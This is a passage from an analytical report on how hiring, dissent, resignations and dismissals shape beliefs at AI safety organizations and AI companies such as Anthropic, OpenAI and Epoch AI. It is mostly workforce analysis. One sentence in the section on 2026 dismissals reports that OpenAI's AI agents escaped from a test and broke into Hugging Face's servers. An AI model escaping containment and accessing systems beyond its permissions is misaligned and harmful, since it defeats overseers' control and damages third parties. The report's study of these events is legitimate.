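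David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. That is convenient, but it also means that their readers are likely to share their assumptions. The need for speed is a better reason to publish before review than to ask only friends to review. An organization in a hurry could pay a few sceptical outsiders to respond within a week.

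### What Anthropic's staff expect from AI

In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*), asking both groups mostly the same questions. Of the employees who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*).

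The staff are much more alike on that question than the public. Two randomly chosen respondents from the company would give the same answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for two members of the public. Nearly two in five random teams of ten from the company would include nobody who did not share the majority's expectation. However, about 120 of the employees who responded did not share it, so the company has plenty of doubters to consult if it wants to.

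The respondents may not represent the whole staff. They would make up about a quarter of a workforce of 5,000, though the company was probably smaller in August. Employees with strong hopes for AI may also have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its future.

The survey also cannot show how the staff came to agree. Imagine three companies that each start with 100 new hires. The first hires 91 people who expect the discovery and 9 who doubt it, and nobody leaves or changes their mind. The second hires 80 believers and 20 doubters, but 12 of the doubters resign, which leaves 80 believers among 88 staff. The third hires 60 believers and 40 doubters, and 31 of the doubters change their minds. A survey would find about 91 percent agreement at all three, whether it came from hiring, resignations or changes of mind.

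Anthropic's growth makes the first explanation somewhat more likely. If the median employee has been there for only nine months, half the staff have had little time to resign or change their minds. In the worked example, a workforce that doubled every year stayed close to the mix of people it hired. But people's forecasts can change quickly, especially when they start using advanced AI all day. Employees also hear a great deal from the chief executive. According to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), Amodei leads through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff, and has established "a constellation of beliefs" in the company.

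Expertise could explain part of the gap with the public. In surveys the Pew Research Center (2025) conducted in 2024, AI experts were far more positive about AI than other Americans. Knowing about AI therefore seems to go with optimism about it, even among people Anthropic did not select. The experts still disagreed among themselves, with men more optimistic than women, and they shared the public's worry that government oversight would be too lax.

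Anthropic's staff were also more likely to say that AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less (59 percent, compared with 26 percent of Americans who use AI at work). More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their present work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Programmers at other companies might answer much as Anthropic's do, because AI is particularly good at programming.

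The two groups reasoned similarly about the consequences. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to different experience of AI rather than different theories of the labour market. That explanation is plausible, but according to the same summary, the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now and disagreed mainly about how fast it will improve. On that question, experience is hard to distinguish from selection, because people who expect rapid progress have more reason to join an AI company.

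A comparison with AI engineers at companies without a safety mission would help separate the effect of expertise from other influences. Anthropic could also ask applicants the same question before their interviews, and ask those it hired again a year later. It would need to ask similar people elsewhere at the same times, since a year of rapid progress could change everyone's forecast.

### Disagreement among researchers

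Interviews with researchers from across the field show more varied views. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organization FAR.AI published in 2024, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected. Seven experts thought the first human-level AI would broadly resemble the language models of the time, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over the world, while two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human control.

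The interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, so the interviews cannot show how common each view is. The sample also included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organizations, whose views several participants criticized. Everyone approached accepted to some extent that AI could threaten humanity's future, but the experts disagreed about much of what followed from that. This is what one would expect if the field selects people for their concern about AI but not for a particular theory of it.

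A varied field can still consist of uniform organizations, as in the earlier example of two four-person teams. The 17 experts may have disagreed mostly with people at other organizations. When asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, some said it had helped the leading AI companies and so encouraged a race, while others said it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause in development. People with such opposed views would probably not apply to the same employer.

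## Who leaves AI safety organizations, and why

Some people take jobs alongside colleagues they disagree with, and a few of them have later left publicly. AI safety organizations don't seem to publish what their departing staff believed, so the evidence comes from individual cases, most of which became known through news reports or online arguments. The people who left the forecasting group Epoch AI doubted that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, while many of those who left OpenAI thought the company wasn't worried enough.

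### Three sceptics leave Epoch AI

Epoch AI measures and forecasts trends in AI. In April 2025 three of its staff, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to found Mechanize, a start-up that makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data for teaching AI systems to do people's jobs. Its stated goal is to automate the whole economy. All three doubted the standard arguments about AI risk. Barnett defended the company by arguing that faster progress would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictable long-term harms big enough to outweigh them.

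The announcement angered many people who worry about AI risk. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which shares their worry, had given Epoch millions of dollars, and now three of Epoch's staff meant to speed up AI. One critic concluded that forecasting and testing organizations should choose their staff more carefully. If former staff use what they gained there to speed up AI, the critic argued, other researchers will share less with forecasters, and funders will doubt that supporting forecasters does any good. But the critic also wanted these organizations to hire people with varied viewpoints to guard against bias.

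An Epoch employee replied that this attitude would create an "intellectual bubble". Forecasters hired because they fear AI will probably produce pessimistic forecasts, and readers who know how the organization hires will give those forecasts less weight.

The harm done by screening depends on how many sceptics it would exclude. Suppose an organization employs ten sceptics and three leave to do something it regrets. Refusing to hire sceptics would have prevented those three departures, but the organization would also have lost the work of the other seven and whatever the three contributed before they left.

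Some participants proposed screening for conduct instead of belief. An organization could hire people of any opinion if they agreed not to use what they learned there to speed up AI, much as journalists of all political views agree not to take money from the people they write about. This is more promising, but it would still restrict mostly sceptics, because someone who thinks faster progress saves lives gives up far more by promising not to accelerate AI than someone who fears it does. Another participant asked whether the same rule should apply to former OpenAI employees who use what they learned there in ways OpenAI dislikes. Many people who support the restriction for AI safety organizations would probably reject it for OpenAI.

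Epoch probably didn't make a hiring mistake, either. Besiroglu was its associate director when it first announced itself, so he helped shape the organization. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, says that he helped start it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and grew more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. He says the staff hold a range of views. Epoch publicly wished the three founders well.

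They may therefore have fitted in well at Epoch but not in the wider community that funded and read its work. Some members of that community doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organization. Sevilla's change of mind also shows that a leader's beliefs can move away from the community's. Evidence, sceptical colleagues, or both may have changed his mind.

The three founders have continued to argue their case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which criticizes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contending that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. They object that the book relies on parables and offers almost no evidence from existing systems. They also reject its comparison of AI training to evolution, arguing that evolution can act only on genes, while training adjusts every part of a neural network directly. They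 expect AI to gain power gradually, which would give developers time to find and fix problems. Some readers replied that the worst dangers might appear only in far more capable systems, so their absence today proves little.

A forecasting organization benefits when its own staff have this argument. The founders now make their case from outside, and they own a company whose prospects depend on it. One participant in the dispute worried that AI optimists can easily find financial opportunities that depend on their not changing their minds. People who earn their living by warning about AI have a similar problem.

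### Safety staff who leave OpenAI

At OpenAI, the people who fit in least have often been those most worried about AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety in 2020 and 2021. They included Dario Amodei, then vice president of research, so OpenAI lost people senior enough to influence its decisions.

A second wave followed in 2024. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI that April, about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of very powerful AI, and only about 16 remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who left included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, co-leaders of the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

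Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone who had left, but suspected they shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building human-level AI and not ready for the consequences. He described people "individually giving up", and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research it published. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial.

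The count comes from one former employee with strong views, and it depends on whom he regarded as safety staff. He also said some members of the dissolved team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Other prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, think the safety community exaggerates the danger, so they would see the departures as less of a loss.

Some of the people who left no longer fit in, even though their own views had not changed. Kokotajlo called OpenAI's opposition to a California safety bill in some sense a betrayal of the plan the industry had in 2022, when he joined the company. Interviewers cannot screen for this, because a candidate may fit perfectly when hired.

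Kokotajlo also warned the people who stayed about groupthink. He said the majority's opinion and employees' own incentives shape which views seem reasonable at an AI company, so it is no surprise when staff conclude that their company should win the race. He was describing conversion, though he had resisted it himself.

### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

People who left in 2026 gave reasons ranging from particular products to the whole strategy of building advanced AI. In February Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans, CNN reported. She warned that users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses and relationships believing it had no ulterior motive. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left the same week. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no specific reason for leaving. Anthropic said he was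 neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilization. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they were racing to build superhuman AI first because they trusted no rival to do it as responsibly. Nolan (2026) describes the post in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

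David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit soon afterwards. He praised his former colleagues but thought that a company rushing between launches could not take enough care. He wanted AI developers to adopt the layered backups and slow planning used at nuclear power stations. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

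Dismissals matter too, since poor fit predicted dismissal better than it predicted resignation at the technology company whose e-mails Srivastava and colleagues studied. In early 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied, and said her firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

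In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and denied punishing them for speaking out. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a testing nonprofit. OpenAI had brought in METR after its own AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts, but outsiders have no good way to choose between them. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the firings had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is right.

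OpenAI has also reorganized its safety work repeatedly. In February it reportedly closed a team that promoted its mission of benefiting all humanity. In July it put safety and research under one leader, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had shut its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and nobody appeared to have lost a job (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

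Dividing up a team can weaken dissent without anyone leaving. Ten people with the same unusual worry can develop it together if they share a team. If their employer spreads them across ten teams of ten, each of them works with nine colleagues who may not share it. But they may also hear about risky decisions earlier and have more chance to influence them.

### Dissenters who stay

After Coxon resigned, two researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superhuman AI. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees at AI companies tended to be more worried.

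This is evidence against the idea that anyone who criticizes an AI company must leave or fall silent, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic keeps people who disagree with it. Many people there believe AI could be catastrophic, and Hubinger's estimate is not extreme even outside the company. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from losing control of AI. Coxon's main dispute with Anthropic was strategic, over whether fear of worse competitors justifies taking part in the race. Someone can share his fear of AI and still think the company should continue.

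Dissenters have also influenced company policy from inside. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. OpenAI said it had a lot of internal debate but ultimately based its positions on what it saw in its own technology.

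These researchers have unusual bargaining power. The most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies must take safety seriously to keep such people. An operations manager with the same opinions could not expect the same attention. An organization that tolerates dissent from its top researchers may tolerate much less from other staff.

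### What the 80 percent retention figure measures

The best-known figure on how long people stay at AI companies comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. It found that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired were still there at the end of their second year. The figure covers only people who had joined at least two years earlier. *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* (Jackson, 2025) gives their hiring dates as 2021 to early 2023. Fortune (2025) instead described the figure as covering employees hired over the last two years, which would include people who had just started.

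| Company | Still employed after two years | Yearly exit rate that would produce this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% |
| DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% |

The last column is this report's own calculation, included to give a sense of how unusual Kokotajlo's count was. At OpenAI's rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. Kokotajlo counted about 14 departures in roughly that time. The comparison is approximate because SignalFire measured recent hires of every kind, while he counted a small group of specialists.

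SignalFire took its data from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update when they leave. SignalFire does not report how many hires each percentage is based on. If Anthropic's figure covered 200 people, the margin of error would be about five or six percentage points either way, so Anthropic's lead over DeepMind could easily be due to chance. The figure is also old, and those hires can make up only a small part of Anthropic's current workforce of more than 5,000. SignalFire (2026) gives no new retention rates for AI companies.

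SignalFire's explanations of the 80 percent retention rate are also hard to reconcile. The 2025 report credits a culture that welcomes "unconventional thinkers". In the interview with Anthropic's recruiter two months later, SignalFire called mission alignment a retention strategy and said most employees stay because they believe in what they are building. Both could be true if Anthropic hires people who share its purpose but think about it in unusual ways, but a retention rate cannot show whether it does. Suppose four organizations each hire 100 people and keep 80 of them for two years.

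| What happens | Dissenters among the 100 hires | Dissenters among the 80 who remain |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenters are as likely to stay as anyone else | 30 | 24 |
| Most dissenters leave, and everyone else stays | 30 | 10 |
| Most dissenters stay but convert | 30 | 6 |
| Interviewers reject nearly all dissenters | 2 | 2 |

All four organizations could advertise the same 80 percent retention rate, although the first has kept the diversity it hired and the last never hired much. Retention would be high if interviewers were good at finding committed people, but also if they were good at finding people who agree with them. To tell these explanations apart, an employer would need to ask recruits for their views on disputed questions when they join, then report retention separately for those who disagreed with the majority.

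Hiring also matters more than departures when a company is growing quickly. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers two to three times as fast as they were losing them. At that pace, a company could lose many of its dissenters and replace them within a year, or it could keep them all while their share of the staff fell.

### Evaporative cooling

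In his 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky described one way departures can change a group. He argued that some cults become more fanatical after a prophecy fails because the failure drives out the members with the most doubts, who had been restraining everyone else. He took the name from physics, where a cloud of atoms cools as the most energetic ones escape, because those left behind have less energy on average.

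Suppose six analysts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5, 15, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent. Their average is 40 percent. If the two lowest leave, the average rises to 55 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. The analyst who said 40 percent used to match the average and is now the most sceptical person in the group. If she becomes uncomfortable and leaves too, the average rises to 60 percent.

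In this version of attrition, the people who leave come from one end of the range. If misfits left from both ends, the group would become more alike, but its average might not change. Yudkowsky concluded that groups should be slow to expel dissenters, because expelling one makes somebody else the odd one out.

On this theory, Epoch should have become more worried about AI after three sceptics left. Outsiders can't check, because there is no public survey of its staff from before and after. Sevilla's scepticism makes a large shift less likely. In Yudkowsky's account, people leave after a failed prediction or a crisis that tests their commitment, but neither preceded these departures. The criticism afterwards was more of a shock, and if Epoch had responded by screening out sceptics, it could have started the process its critics wanted to avoid.

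OpenAI in 2024 is a better match, though in the opposite direction. The people who left were unusually worried about AI, and they left after a series of shocks. Late in 2023, for example, the board fired chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned, and three directors focused on safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo said that people who concentrated on safety were becoming more marginal, and the analyst who said 40 percent might feel the same way. Fourteen departures would barely change the average opinion at a company with a couple of thousand employees, but they would have a much greater effect on the small teams where those people had worked.

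Later events also suggest that cooling can be reversed. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior OpenAI researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI had hired many people since 2024, and its models' behaviour had given everyone new reasons to worry. Yudkowsky's theory, like the case of the six analysts, leaves out recruits and new evidence.

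Anthropic fits the attrition pattern least well. Coxon, who was very worried about AI, resigned, but Hubinger and Marks stayed and spoke more openly. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, the most worried people are not leaving in large numbers.

### Moves between companies

Some people who left OpenAI went to Anthropic, including Leike and the co-founder John Schulman in 2024. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

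If people move partly because of what they believe, each company can become more uniform while the field remains as divided as before. Suppose two companies have 100 researchers each, and half the researchers at each company think AI is an urgent danger. Over a few years, 24 people move from the first company to the second, 18 of them worried about AI. Three people who are not worried move the other way, so the ratio of moves is 8 to 1.

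| | Worried staff at the first company | Worried staff at the second company | Worried researchers at both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| After | 32 of 79 (41%) | 68 of 121 (56%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Coxon's comparison of the two companies suggests a difference of this kind, though it is one person's impression. We can't tell from the real ratios what the engineers believed. SignalFire expected some engineers to leave DeepMind's larger, longer-serving team for a fashionable start-up, and it suggested that engineers like to work on products they admire. If engineers move because they enjoy using Claude, their moves don't sort the two companies by their views on risk.

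Moves can also change what the companies do. Anthropic's founders took their objections with them from OpenAI and started a competitor. If Coxon is right about the race, their departure kept their views in the field but also added to the pressure that later made him resign.

### Pay, exhaustion and better offers

People who disagree with an employer may leave or stay for reasons unrelated to the disagreement, such as pay. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, often a large part, which employees receive gradually over several years, so anyone who leaves early gives some up. This can keep a dissenter from leaving, particularly while the shares are rising in value. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic would not match Meta's highest offers and that its employees were staying anyway. That is some evidence that they care about more than money, but he was describing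 his own company, and its staff had good financial reasons to stay. Once they can sell their shares, more of them may leave simply because they can afford to.

The chance to start a company is another possible explanation, especially for Mechanize. SignalFire's 2026 report found that new graduates of leading American computer science programmes were twice as likely to call themselves founders as the class of 2022. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil might have founded a company even if the AI safety community had agreed with them. But their beliefs probably influenced which company they founded, since people who expected automation to end in disaster would be unlikely to want to speed it up.

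Exhaustion is harder to assess. None of the leavers described here gave it as their main reason in their statements, but people may prefer to cite a principle publicly. Someone tired of constant launches may also lose patience with her employer's strategy sooner. Turnover is high in the industry as well. In February 2026 two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI quit within 24 hours, leaving only half of the original co-founders, and CNN could not immediately establish why.

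Nobody has records for these AI organizations like the ones that let Chan separate misfit from poor performance among engineers.

### Exits that stay private

The cases that became public are probably unusual. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 5 of them because of safety. If 4 of those 5 explain themselves publicly, and only 5 of the other 95 do, readers see 9 explanations, 4 of them about safety. They might conclude that nearly half of all departures were over safety, when only 5% were.

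Some dissenters also get more publicity than others. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after Coxon's post went viral. A researcher who leaves a safety organization because she has come to think the danger is exaggerated has less reason to announce it, and newspapers have less reason to report it. The Epoch departures became well known because the three sceptics were launching a company and needed publicity.

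At the exit rate SignalFire's figure implies, a company with 5,000 employees would lose more than 500 people a year. Sharma and Coxon are among the few people whose departures from Anthropic in 2026 drew wide attention. The other people who left may have included many dissenters or hardly any.
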